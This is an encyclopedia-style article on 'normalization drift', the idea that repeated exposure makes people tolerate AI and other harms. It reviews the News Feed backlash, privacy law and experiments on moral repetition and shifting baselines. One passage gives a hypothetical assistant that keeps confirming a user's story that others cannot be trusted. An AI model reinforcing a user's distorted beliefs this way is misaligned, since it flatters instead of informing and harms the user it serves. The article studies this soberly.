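# Normalization drift and the gradual acceptance of AI harms

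## What is normalization drift?

Normalization drift is a gradual shift in what people accept, caused by exposure rather than new evidence that the thing is harmless. Applied to artificial intelligence, it is the hypothesis that people who repeatedly encounter a harmful or questionable use of AI come to treat it as ordinary and complain about it less. Companies and governments would then have less reason to correct it, and the harm would continue. The idea draws on psychology, accident research and privacy law, where the worry is older than today's AI.

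### From outrage to routine: the News Feed

People have lived with Facebook's News Feed long enough for it to show the whole sequence of normalization drift, although it is not an AI product in the current sense. Before September 2006, Facebook users had to visit a friend's page to see what had changed. News Feed collected the changes, such as a new photograph, a new friend or the end of a relationship, and automatically sent them to all of the person's friends. Users called it "stalkerish". The largest protest group had 284,000 members when Time magazine covered the revolt a day after the launch, as Teller reported in the Harvard Crimson. Later that month, Schneier (2006) put the figure at more than 700,000 in *Lessons From the Facebook Riots*.

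Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, responded in a post, "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you" (Fortune, 2016). Within days the company added controls. According to Internet News' *Facebook Fixes Feed Problem*, these let users stop the feed from announcing that they had commented on a photo, added a friend, left a group or changed their relationship status. The same information stayed on their profiles, where anyone who would have seen it in the feed could still look it up.

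After that the protest died away. Two years later a post on a Harvard blog, *Facebook Stalking* (2008), observed that people had got used to the feed and that it was hard to imagine Facebook without it. The Nation's *About Facebook* was more critical, saying that the activism had waned and the surveillance continued "largely unabated". In 2016 an anniversary article looked back at the angry headlines.

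This looks like drift, though it falls well short of proof. The International Business Times reported that the protest's organisers said the new controls met most of their basic complaints, so some of the silence came from people who had got what they asked for. It is also unclear what they had lost. *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck* (boyd, 2008) pointed out that the data were already accessible to anyone who made the effort, and that people were disturbed mainly by the sense of exposure and invasion. That sense can fade while the exposure itself stays the same. We cannot tell from the public record of the case whether users stopped noticing a real loss or got over a fright.

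### The terms

A baseline is the state of affairs that a person or institution uses to judge whether something is abnormal. In 2006 the baseline was a site where people had to go and look for things themselves, and by 2008 it was the feed. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) defines drift similarly, as a gradual and often unnoticed movement away from a baseline, towards a state that the system would not typically reach on its own. The paper is about people who use AI repeatedly, and it separates changes in belief and confidence from the changes in judgment and behaviour that follow. It also allows for drift to spread when people who use AI influence people who do not.

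A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, while an injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of. A student in 2008 could think that everyone lets the feed broadcast their break-ups without thinking that anyone approves of it. The worry about drift is that the first belief leads to the second. In *Living Above The Algorithm*, a review of research on AI, ethics and normalization, McLoughlin (2026) locates the ethical problem in this step, because people can mistake what is common for what is legitimate, although normalization is not bad in itself and often replaces something worse.

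Synthetic media are images, video, sound or text that software has made or altered. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) uses the term for outputs that imitate what people make. Used broadly, the term also includes face filters, which retouch a person's own picture, conversations with chatbots, and deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did or said.

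Some synthetic media never shock their users. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) uses the term "banal deception" for deceptive mechanisms so built into a medium that users cannot tell them apart from the medium itself. The humanlike, gendered voices of Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri are examples. Nobody takes Siri for a person, yet users respond to its voice socially, and users of the companion chatbot Replika can grow strongly attached to it while knowing that it is software. Natale does not treat all of this as harm, since cinema also works by illusion. But when a deception is this ordinary from the start, a lack of complaints is weak evidence of whether anyone's standards have changed.

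Cumulative harm builds up over many acts or interactions, none of which is alarming alone. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is kind, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may keep confirming the same story and get better at confirming it, until the user finds other explanations hard to consider. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens in every system. They also caution that a change in a user is not in itself a harm, since advice is supposed to change people. Anyone who claims that drift is harmful therefore has to name the bad outcome and connect it to the use of AI.

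The same discipline applies to norms. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, a critique of an article on performance-enhancing drugs, argues that it is circular to say a behaviour is "eroding" ethical norms when the norm is simply the one that condemns that behaviour. Anyone making the charge has to name the norm and defend it. For the News Feed, one candidate is that people should control who learns about their private lives, and the controls of 2006 arguably served that norm quite well.

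### A new phrase for several older ideas

"Normalization drift" has no settled definition in the literature, and writers also use similar terms. The Ethics Centre, for example, uses "value drift" for a gradual change in what feels normal or acceptable inside an organisation as staff adapt their work to what generative AI makes easy. Most of the research is recent. In January 2026, McLoughlin searched two databases and found 46 papers that dealt with AI, ethics and normalization together, 30 of them from 2025.

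The ideas behind the phrase are much older. One is the normalization of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept repeated anomalies. Another, from ecology, is shifting baselines, in which each generation takes the conditions it first met as natural. A third, from psychology, is the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like something more simply because it is familiar. In medicine, *How Harnessing Patient Voice Can Identify Drift towards Boundaries of Acceptable Performance* (Wiig et al.) describes how small reductions in the quality of care add up, so that a hospital can drift towards its safety margins when staff do not act on what patients and families tell them.

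### The causal chain

Put together as a claim about AI, these ideas make a chain with five links.

1. Exposure rises: people meet the practice more often.
2. Moral judgment softens: people judge the same practice less harshly than before.
3. People complain about it less and vote on it less.
4. Companies and regulators correct it less.
5. The harm persists or grows.

The fullest published argument of this kind concerns surveillance. In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024) distinguish small intrusions ("nicks") from large ones ("chops"). A nick is a use of technology that exposes people somewhat more but carries little risk of immediate harm, such as a doorbell camera or a sensor in a watch. A chop carries a significant and immediate risk. They argue that because lawmakers target chops and leave nicks alone, nicks multiply, and people get used to them and come to expect less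 privacy.

The decline matters because what counts as a violation under American privacy law depends on people's expectations. When expectations fall, the legal threshold moves with them, and the next, larger intrusion no longer crosses it. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a school that starts with fitness trackers in gym class, then monitors pupils' brain activity to see whether they are paying attention, and finally feeds comprehensive brain scans into a machine-learning system, with each step not very far from the last. On this argument, softer judgment can weaken regulation directly, even if people still complain, because judges rely on what people expect.

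The law professor Orin Kerr argues instead that when new tools threaten to expand police power, judges strengthen legal protections to restore the old balance. Hartzog and colleagues reply that current surveillance law makes this impossible. If Kerr is right even some of the time, more lenient public judgment does not necessarily lead to weaker rules.

The psychology is the weaker half of Hartzog and colleagues' case, and they are candid about its limits. They distinguish "unexceptional habituation", in which people stop thinking about cameras because cameras are everywhere, from "favorably disposed normalization", in which the routine of being watched makes people regard surveillance as acceptable or even desirable. They grant that it is still unclear whether the second effect exists, how widespread it is and how far it transfers between settings. Answering these questions would take studies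 that follow people over years, and Hartzog and colleagues think lawmakers should not wait for them. That may well be sound policy, but it remains unproven that exposure to surveillance makes people judge it less harshly.

Each link needs its own evidence, though it is easy to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next. For example, US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated political ads in the 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Many of the ads did not disclose the use of AI, which Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attributed to a patchwork of state laws. Exposure has therefore almost certainly risen steeply, but we can't tell from spending figures whether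 voters now mind such ads less. The ads can also continue without winning people over. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

It is also a mistake to infer from growing harm that people have come to judge it less harshly. Surveillance can grow for many other reasons, and Hartzog and colleagues list several, including cheaper equipment, strong commercial incentives, secrecy, and emergency measures that outlast the emergency. These would all have an effect even if the public disapproved as strongly as ever.

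### What drift is not

Four other processes can also result in a widespread practice that few people object to. They require different responses, so it matters which one is occurring.

People may become less worried about a technology because they have learned that it is harmless. A user who feared the News Feed but saw nobody harmed over two years has some evidence, so a milder opinion is reasonable. Normalization drift is the part of the change in opinion that such evidence does not justify. The two are hard to separate in practice, because every uneventful encounter both adds to the repetition and provides a little reassurance. Cumulative harm makes this harder, because a person can get real reassurance from many encounters that are not alarming individually and still be wrong about the total harm.

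Resignation is easy to mistake for acceptance because people who feel either way rarely complain. In *Acquiescence*, Sloan and Warner (2021) distinguish people who resist surveillance from people who acquiesce to it. Both groups object equally, but the first tries to prevent surveillance, while the second goes along with it to avoid trouble and get on with their lives. A company can't tell resigned users from contented ones by counting complaints, but a survey that asked whether the practice was wrong might well reveal the difference.

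The difference also affects how the public may behave later. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes populations that dislike the status quo but keep quiet because objecting is too risky. Once the risk appears to fall, they can change course very quickly, and each person who does so makes it easier for the next. A resigned public can therefore revolt without much warning because it still privately disapproves, unlike a public whose moral judgment has softened.

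People can also come to accept a practice because someone persuades them. Zuckerberg argued in 2006 that the feed already respected users' existing privacy settings. A user convinced by this had changed their mind for a reason, and could change it back if the reason turned out to be bad. But people also produce reasons after the fact. Hartzog and colleagues describe users who are uneasy about Facebook, feel unable to leave, and tell themselves that privacy is dead anyway or was always overrated. Their discomfort at staying came before the argument, though from outside this looks like persuasion. The Ethics Centre adds that generative AI instantly supplies confident, professional-sounding reasons, and so may change what people in an organisation count as a good reason.

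Finally, the population itself may change. As older people die or leave and younger people with different views replace them, average opinion moves even though no individual has changed their mind. Anyone who joined Facebook after September 2006, for example, had never used it without the feed and had nothing to get used to. Researchers can easily mistake this generational replacement for drift if they use polls that draw a fresh sample each year. To tell the two apart, they have to follow the same people over time, or at least compare people born in the same years. Generational replacement can still be harmful, since newcomers can take an existing harm as their baseline, but it does not involve exposure wearing down anyone's judgment.

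Many AI companies release systems in steps so that they and society can learn from actual use what needs correcting. This policy, called iterative deployment, depends on people continuing to notice and report harm. If normalization drift is real, reports would decline first for the harms people encounter most often.

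## Does repeated exposure make wrongdoing seem less wrong?

In experiments, people judge a wrongdoing slightly less harshly if they have read about it before. Psychologists call this the moral repetition effect. The effect is the most direct evidence for the second link in the chain, the claim that exposure softens moral judgment.

### False headlines, labelled as false

In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) began with twelve fake news headlines about American politics that had circulated online, half likely to please Republicans and half likely to please Democrats. Participants first saw six of these, picked at random, and rated how interesting or funny they were. After a short distraction, the researchers told participants plainly that the events in the headlines had not happened. Participants then saw all twelve and rated, on a 100-point scale, how unethical it would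 be to publish each one.

The warning was included because people tend to believe statements they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Participants who believed a headline might have judged it less harshly for that reason alone. The warning worked in the first experiment, where participants believed the familiar headlines no more than the new ones and mistook a headline for true only about 6% of the time, but they still judged the familiar ones less harshly.

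The table shows the average ratings in all four experiments. The last column, dz, is a standardised effect size. It is the average gap between a person's ratings of new and familiar items, divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. By convention, a dz of 0.2 is considered small.

| Experiment | People | Earlier viewings | Warned that headlines were false | Familiar headlines | New headlines | dz |
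|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 4 | Yes | 66.37 | 70.44 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 796 | 1 | Yes | 75.74 | 77.13 | 0.15 |
| 3, judging by instinct | 761 in both groups | 4 | Yes | 65.38 | 68.23 | 0.21 |
| 3, judging after deliberation | (as above) | 4 | Yes | 70.11 | 71.56 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 296 | 4 | No | 52.80 | 57.43 | 0.28 |

A single earlier viewing was enough to produce the effect. The fourth experiment left out the warning, because people on social media rarely get one, and asked about sharing headlines instead of publishing them. This time belief in the familiar headlines rose, from 24 to 29 points out of 100. People also liked them more and thought more users had seen them. When Effron and Raj controlled for these three changes, the difference in moral judgment shrank from 4.6 points to 2.0 but did not disappear.

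At the end of that experiment, participants had to pick four of the twelve headlines to pass on to people in a later study. On average they picked 2.25 familiar headlines and 1.75 new ones. This was a choice, not just a rating, but everyone had to share four headlines, so it can't show that repetition makes people share more false news overall. The researchers also couldn't test whether softer moral judgment influenced the choice. People may have picked headlines they liked or believed.

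Effron and Raj suspected that familiar information feels true because it is easier to process, even to someone who knows it is false. If so, careful thought should weaken the effect. In the third experiment, they asked half the participants to deliberate and type two reasons before each rating, and the other half to go with their first instinct. The effect was about half as large among those who deliberated, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also mentioned a rival explanation, that people react with weaker feelings to things they have encountered before, and later experiments have favoured it.

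### Other kinds of wrongdoing

Fake news is an odd test case because the offence is spreading the same headline that participants keep seeing. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) tested a wider range of wrongdoing in seven experiments with 3,301 people of 55 nationalities. Participants judged real and hypothetical business misconduct, everyday wrongdoings, breaches of basic moral principles, and the sharing of fake news. They rated acts as less unethical and less deserving of punishment when they had read the same descriptions before.

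Repeated reading also reduced the negative emotion that an act aroused, and people who felt less negative emotion judged the act less harshly. When Effron told some participants to base their judgments on reason instead of emotion, repetition no longer made their judgments more lenient. This is stronger evidence for the emotional explanation than a correlation would be, because Effron changed how much people relied on their feelings instead of only measuring what they felt. It also suggests a limit to drift, since someone who stops to work out why a practice is wrong may be less affected by having seen it many times, though few people do this with everything they see online.

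### Two weeks of text messages

In the laboratory, people viewed the wrongdoings repeatedly and gave their final judgment minutes later. In ordinary life, people are distracted, days pass between viewings, and dulled feelings can recover. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, therefore sent descriptions of wrongdoing to people's phones.

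For 15 days, 607 American adults from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received five headlines a day, one every two hours. To encourage them to read the headlines, the study paid them five cents for each reply saying how interesting a headline was. The test headlines described corporate misconduct, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby or headphones exploding in a man's ear, without naming the company. The test headlines were all false, though participants learned this only at the end. True headlines filled the remaining slots so that everyone received the same number of messages.

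On day 16 each participant rated sixteen wrongdoings described in headlines, eight familiar and eight new. Counting the final survey, participants had seen two of the familiar headlines 2 times, two 4 times, two 8 times and two 16 times, which meant seeing the last two every day. The researchers rotated headlines among these schedules across groups of participants, so an especially shocking headline could not distort the result. Because every participant rated both familiar and new headlines, the many dropouts could not have left the two conditions with different kinds of people.

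Participants rated the familiar wrongdoings 79.40 for unethicality on a 100-point scale, and the new ones 80.85. The effect size (dz) was 0.12, about half that found in laboratory experiments with similar headlines.

This is a very small effect. Both averages are close to the top of the scale, so people still considered acts such as slapping a baby wrong. The standard deviation across headlines was about 11.5 points, eight times the effect of repetition. If the gaps between each person's ratings of familiar and new wrongdoings follow a bell curve, a dz of 0.12 means that about 55 people in 100 would rate the familiar ones as less wrong and 45 would rate them as more wrong.

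Pillai and colleagues argue that the shift could still matter when millions of people read about the same scandal repeatedly. That may be true, but only if slightly milder ratings lead some people to act differently, for example by not complaining or not boycotting, and the experiment did not measure such behavior.

Participants are unlikely to have simply given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked what they thought the study was about, only 3 of the 607 mentioned a link between exposure and moral judgment, and another 14 mentioned desensitisation or changing feelings.

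#### More views, less and less difference

Each additional view softened judgment by less than the one before. The model that Pillai and colleagues fitted to the ratings was:

unethicality = 80.82 − 0.80 × ln(number of views)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the number of views lowers the rating by about 0.55 points. Going from one view to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen, and a headline seen sixteen times is rated about 2.2 points lower than one seen once. Nobody has tested whether the curve continues far beyond the data. If it did, a thousand views would lower the rating by about 5.5 points, to roughly 75.

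On this evidence, repetition alone will not make a serious wrong seem acceptable. Most of its softening effect comes early, so a public that has already seen a practice a dozen times will judge it only slightly less harshly after seeing it more.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. In one of Effron's earlier experiments, judgments softened between the first and second viewings but not between the second and sixth. Pillai and colleagues suggest that the later change was too small to detect. But on their own curve, judgments should fall about 0.9 points between the second and sixth viewings, more than they fall between the first and second. The earlier result looks more like a single step down. Still, Pillai and colleagues tested a wider range of viewings, and their data fit the logarithmic curve better than a single step, so theirs is the better estimate for now.

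#### Anger as the go-between

Participants also rated how angry each wrongdoing made them and how unusual it seemed. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third variable. To estimate the effect through anger, they multiplied the change in anger associated with repetition by the change in moral judgment associated with anger.

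The statistical model puts the total effect at 1.43 points, slightly below the gap between the two averages. Lower anger accounted for about 0.97 of those points, and the wrongdoing seeming less unusual accounted for about 0.25. Mediation analysis cannot prove that one thing caused another, as Pillai and colleagues acknowledge. People gave all these ratings in one sitting, and someone who has decided that an act is not so bad may report less anger for that reason. The earlier finding that instructions to use reason removed the effect strengthens the case for emotion.

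Participants minded familiar wrongdoings less, even though they rated familiar headlines as truer than new ones, at 51.12 against 47.33 points. The difference in belief makes the result more surprising, because a scandal that people believe should, if anything, upset them more than one they doubt.

### When everyone else is angry

The repeated text messages contained no information about what other people thought, but outside experiments, a scandal often keeps reappearing because others are angry about it. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, proposed that the effect of this repetition depends on which of two opposing processes is stronger. Seeing the same wrongdoing again dulls emotion, which makes people more lenient, but hearing about it from several sources also implies that it has become infamous, which makes them harsher.

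In five preregistered experiments, whose plans were recorded in advance, 3,939 people rated corporate wrongdoings, some of which they had already seen repeatedly from different news outlets or social media users. In the first two experiments, measures of emotion and perceived infamy supported both parts of the theory.

Repeated exposure usually made wrongdoing seem less wrong. The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* gives the figures for two of the experiments. In one, 1,003 British participants read headlines from different news outlets and rated familiar wrongdoings at 68.65 and new ones at 70.52. In the other, 807 participants saw the same headline in posts from different social media users and rated familiar wrongdoings at 72.58 and new ones at 75.67.

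In one of the main experiments, participants saw that each familiar wrongdoing had drawn more than a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled their emotions, but they condemned the wrongdoing about as harshly as before. This suggests that seeing so much public anger offset the effect of duller emotions on their judgment.

Brady and Effron's theory also predicts that repetition has less effect when it comes from several sources than when it comes from no particular source. Repetition from several sources did have less effect than repetition in two comparable experiments from 2022, where the difference was 3.11 points. This comparison is weak support because it barely reached statistical significance and the earlier experiments had told participants in advance that the news was fake.

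The researchers also wrongly predicted that repetition would have less effect on people who imagined that their ratings would be visible to friends and strangers on social media. It softened their judgments by 3.92 points, compared with 2.25 for people who thought their ratings would stay private. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it gives no sign that an audience keeps people's judgments strict.

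If Brady and Effron are right, the chain from exposure to persistent harm may reinforce itself. Visible complaints show that a harm is notorious, which keeps judgment firm even in people who no longer feel much about it. If complaints become less common, that signal is lost and nothing offsets the dulled feeling. A harmful practice that was never a scandal would lack this protection from the start. Nobody has tested this sequence, but it gives a reason to expect judgment to soften more for quiet, everyday harms than for notorious ones.

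### Tests by other researchers

Daniel Effron is an author of all the studies described so far, so it matters whether others get the same result. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, repeated the fake-news work with a larger and more recent set of false headlines. The study was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data, so a disappointing result would not prevent publication. They found that repetition again reduced moral condemnation, and called this a clear conceptual replication.

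Experiments on repetition often ask people how accurate the headlines are, which could itself change the moral ratings by drawing attention to whether they are true. Orchinik and colleagues looked into this possible flaw but did not find enough evidence to say whether such questions alter the effect of repetition.

In *True and Moral by Repetition*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) studied a much milder wrong than corporate crime. They showed people flattering stereotypes, such as "Italians are family-oriented", for two seconds each. They then explained why it can be harmful to judge individuals by their group, and asked how wrong it would be to apply each stereotype to someone new. The 90 people who answered this question gave an average rating of 42.10 out of 100 for stereotypes they had already seen and 44.20 for new ones, a standardized difference (dz) of 0.27. The statistical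 support is modest, since the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the effect exists as if it does not.

Ratings in the study shifted by only about two points, even though they were near the middle of the scale, where one might expect people to be unsure and easier to sway. These middling ratings make the study useful because many questionable uses of AI are probably closer to a flattering stereotype than to slapping a baby.

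### From "common" to "moral"

Exposure could also soften people's judgment of an act without dulling their feelings about it. People may assume that a familiar act is common, and that a common act is acceptable. Lindström and colleagues (2018) call the second inference, from a descriptive norm to an injunctive norm, the "common is moral" heuristic. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe argue that the everyday idea of "normal" blends what is average with what is ideal, so a person who calls something normal may be both describing it and partly approving of it. This may be one reason people make the inference easily. The same blend can also slow the drift, because a practice that people clearly think is bad will seem less normal than its frequency would suggest.

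Researchers disagree about whether perceived commonness explains the moral repetition effect. Effron and Raj found that the effect remained after they controlled for how popular people thought a headline was. But this is an indirect test, because by popularity they meant how many social media users had seen the headline, not how many people publish false news. Effron found mixed support for an explanation based on social norms. Norms played a part in the text-message study, but anger accounted for about four times as much of the effect. Mattavelli and colleagues mention commonness as a possible cause but did not measure it.

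The heuristic's small role with headlines may partly reflect the design of the experiments. Reading sixteen times about one flight attendant who slapped a baby gives a person no information about how often flight attendants slap babies. But someone who sees friends, colleagues and celebrities all using the same AI tool has real evidence that its use is widespread. The headline results are therefore weak evidence about the heuristic's role in daily life.

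### From headlines to AI products

None of these studies tested people's reactions to using AI. The closest was one of the sixteen headlines that Pillai and colleagues asked people to rate, which alleged that a messaging app was using its photo filters to build a facial recognition database for the FBI and CIA. Participants only read about the app, as they did with everything else, and did not use it, enjoy it or have friends on it.

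This difference could strengthen or weaken the effect. People who benefit from a product have a motive to excuse it that newspaper readers lack, and habit may dull their reactions further. But someone harmed directly by a product may become angrier with each encounter, which experiments with headlines about strangers could not detect.

These experiments also don't test whether people become more tolerant of a whole kind of conduct, as the drift hypothesis predicts. Under that hypothesis, a person who has seen a hundred deepfakes should mind the next one less, even if it is new to them. The experiments compare the same people's ratings of familiar and new examples of the same kind. If two weeks of corporate scandals had made participants more tolerant of corporate misconduct in general, their ratings of the new headlines would have fallen too, and the comparison would not have shown the change.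 Pillai and colleagues had no control group without messages, so their 1.43 points measure how far people got used to particular stories. General tolerance could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

To test whether repeated exposure makes a practice seem less wrong, researchers would have to ask people about the practice as a whole, as surveys on sexual deepfakes do, and compare those who have encountered it often with similar people who have not. An experiment could better isolate the effect of exposure by randomly assigning people to two groups and exposing only one.

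The study was also short, and the final survey came as little as a day after some of the messages. Pillai and colleagues sent some headlines throughout the fortnight and others only near the end, but the headlines sent close together were also the most recent, so the researchers did not analyse the effect of spacing. These data don't show whether the softening fades within a month or builds up over years. The wrongdoing also stayed the same throughout, whereas AI products change, and people may react differently to a practice that gradually gets worse.

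The result from the first experiments carries over most readily to AI, because it bears on a remedy that companies already use. Participants judged familiar falsehoods more leniently even though the researchers had just told them that every headline was false. For this reason, Effron and Raj doubted that Facebook's warnings on false stories would be enough to stop people from spreading them. The same doubt applies to labels that identify a video as AI-made. A label can keep viewers from being fooled, but they may still object to such videos a little less as they see more of them.

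## Why can slow change escape notice?

Slow change can escape notice because people compare what they see with what they are used to, and what they are used to changes too. Each step looks small, even when the steps have added up to a large change. The evidence for this comes from research on fish stocks, weather, cheating and coloured dots, and it varies a lot in quality. The experiments on repeated headlines did not test this explanation.

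### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described how experts in his field judged whether fish had become scarcer. He later wrote in The Solutions Journal that every generation measures change against the world it first sees and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations, so the standard moves. Pauly called this "shifting baselines". A young fisherman can regard a catch of a few scrawny sardines as natural, while an old one remembers a sea full of much larger animals.

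The original article was a short essay rather than a study, and it offered a plausible idea for others to test. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly recalled writing it quickly to fill a page after another contributor failed to deliver.

In Pauly's version, the baseline shifts as one generation replaces another, which takes decades. Most AI products are only a few years old, so for them it matters more whether a person's baseline also shifts within their own lifetime.

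Slow change can escape notice because people's baseline for what is normal moves with it. The best evidence that this happens within a few years comes from what people write about the weather. The proverb of the boiling frog, which jumps out of hot water but stays in slowly heated water until it cooks, isn't evidence because real frogs leave slowly heated water.

### When strange weather stops being strange

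*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) is based on 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the tweets about weather in each county each week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

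People commented more when the weather was unusual for the place and season, but they commented less on the same temperatures in counties that had already had several years of similar weather. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the old average drew extra comment at first, but no longer did after more than five straight years of such weeks. Comment on unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate is less precise.

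From these patterns the researchers worked out the baseline that people seemed to be using. It was a weighted average of the weather between two and eight years earlier, with the years from two to four counting most:

baseline this year = w₂ × (temperature 2 years ago) + … + w₈ × (temperature 8 years ago)

The weights w₂ to w₈ add up to 1. Moore and colleagues applied this baseline to 40 high-emissions simulations of the 21st century. The country grew much hotter in these simulations, yet on average 26% of years still counted as cooler than expected.

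People might have stopped commenting on the weather because they had learned to cope with it, for example by buying warmer coats. To check, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, when people no longer found the temperatures remarkable.

This matters for the drift hypothesis because people commented less while a measured harm persisted. It also suggests that the chain from exposure to persistent harm doesn't always require moral judgment to soften. Nobody is to blame for a cold week, so people had no moral judgment to soften. They commented less because they were no longer surprised.

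However, surprise probably matters less to someone who complains to a company for a refund or an apology than to someone who tweets about the weather. Moore and colleagues also looked only at average temperatures, and they think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

The way a trend is presented can restore some of the surprise that is lost when change is slow. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed people the same warming trend either as a series of winter temperatures or as a record of whether a lake had frozen each year. People who saw the yes-or-no record judged the effect of climate change to be greater, partly because they thought they saw a sudden shift. The underlying change was gradual in both versions, so the yes-or-no record was slightly misleading.

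### Getting used to dishonesty

Unlike the weather, a company that keeps lowering its standards can be blamed for the change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports the best-known experiments on whether observers tolerate gradual misconduct. The results fit the drift hypothesis very well, but one of the two researchers no longer believes them.

Participants looked at photographs of a jar containing about $10 in pennies. For each photograph, they approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the amount. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better, but they risked a $5 penalty if caught in a random check.

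One group saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw identical estimates. In the first experiment, with 76 people, the gradual group approved 52% of these inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24%. Three further experiments had similar results. Even when participants were paid only for judging accuracy correctly, the gradual group approved 19% and the abrupt group 3%.

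In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators report on their joint papers, that he had helped directly replicate a representative study from the paper. The replication did not confirm the original result, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). The failed replication is reason enough not to rely on the 2009 data, though Harvard's decision does not by itself show that anything was wrong with them.

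Other researchers have studied how people's own cheating grows gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues, who argue that small misdeeds are easier to justify and so make larger ones more likely. Big Think reports that when the reward for cheating on a problem-solving task rose in steps, 50% of participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round, and 60% cheated for $2.50 a problem in the last. Of those who had no chance to cheat until the last round, only about 30% did.

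Four studies of bribery found that the path to corruption may sometimes be "a steep cliff instead of a slippery slope", according to PsyPost's *When 'golden opportunity' to bribe arises, it's hard to pass up* (2017). Taking a single tempting chance may be easier to excuse than committing a series of small offences, because each offence needs its own excuse.

Both lines of work concern people who do wrong and profit from it. They might help explain how standards slip inside a company, but they provide little information about the public, which watches from outside. Without the 2009 paper, little experimental evidence supports the idea that observers forgive misconduct more readily when it worsens slowly.

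### When bad examples become common

A baseline can also move because the mix of examples changes, even if no single example gets worse. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and judged whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some participants, the researchers then cut that share in stages to 6%. As blue dots became rare, these participants widened their idea of "blue" to include dots they had earlier called purple.

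The same thing happened with moral judgments in another experiment, where 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. A typical ambiguous proposal involved telling volunteers that a plant was a natural remedy for itching when it would cause itching.

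One explanation is that people judge an example partly by how it ranks among others they have seen recently. Suppose proposals are divided equally into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. A proposal in the middle of the ambiguous group is then worse than about 50% of them. If only 4% are unethical and the rest are split evenly between ethical and ambiguous, the same proposal is worse than about 72%.

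The reverse case, in which bad examples become common, matters more for drift. Levari and colleagues tested this once, with 22 students and coloured dots. As the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, participants became less likely to call a given dot blue, so their concept of blue narrowed. If moral concepts narrow in the same way, people who see many malicious deepfakes would start to judge borderline ones acceptable. The headline experiments could not detect this kind of tolerance, which extends to a whole type of conduct. But the ethics experiment only made bad examples rarer, so it doesn't show that people become more lenient when bad examples are common.

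The paper also gives little support to the boiling-frog idea that change escapes notice because it is slow. In one experiment, the share of blue dots fell gradually for some participants and all at once for others. The concept of blue widened in both groups, with no significant difference between them. With only 37 participants, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but it suggests that people adjust to how common something is, whether that changes slowly or suddenly.

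Warnings didn't prevent the effect, nor did an instruction to be consistent, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin, female bodies* (Dolan, 2022) reports that seeing mostly thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. But the effect isn't universal. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Albrecht and Spektor, 2025) notes that it appeared in judgments of women's bodies but not of men's, which is hard to explain if people simply adjust to whatever is common.

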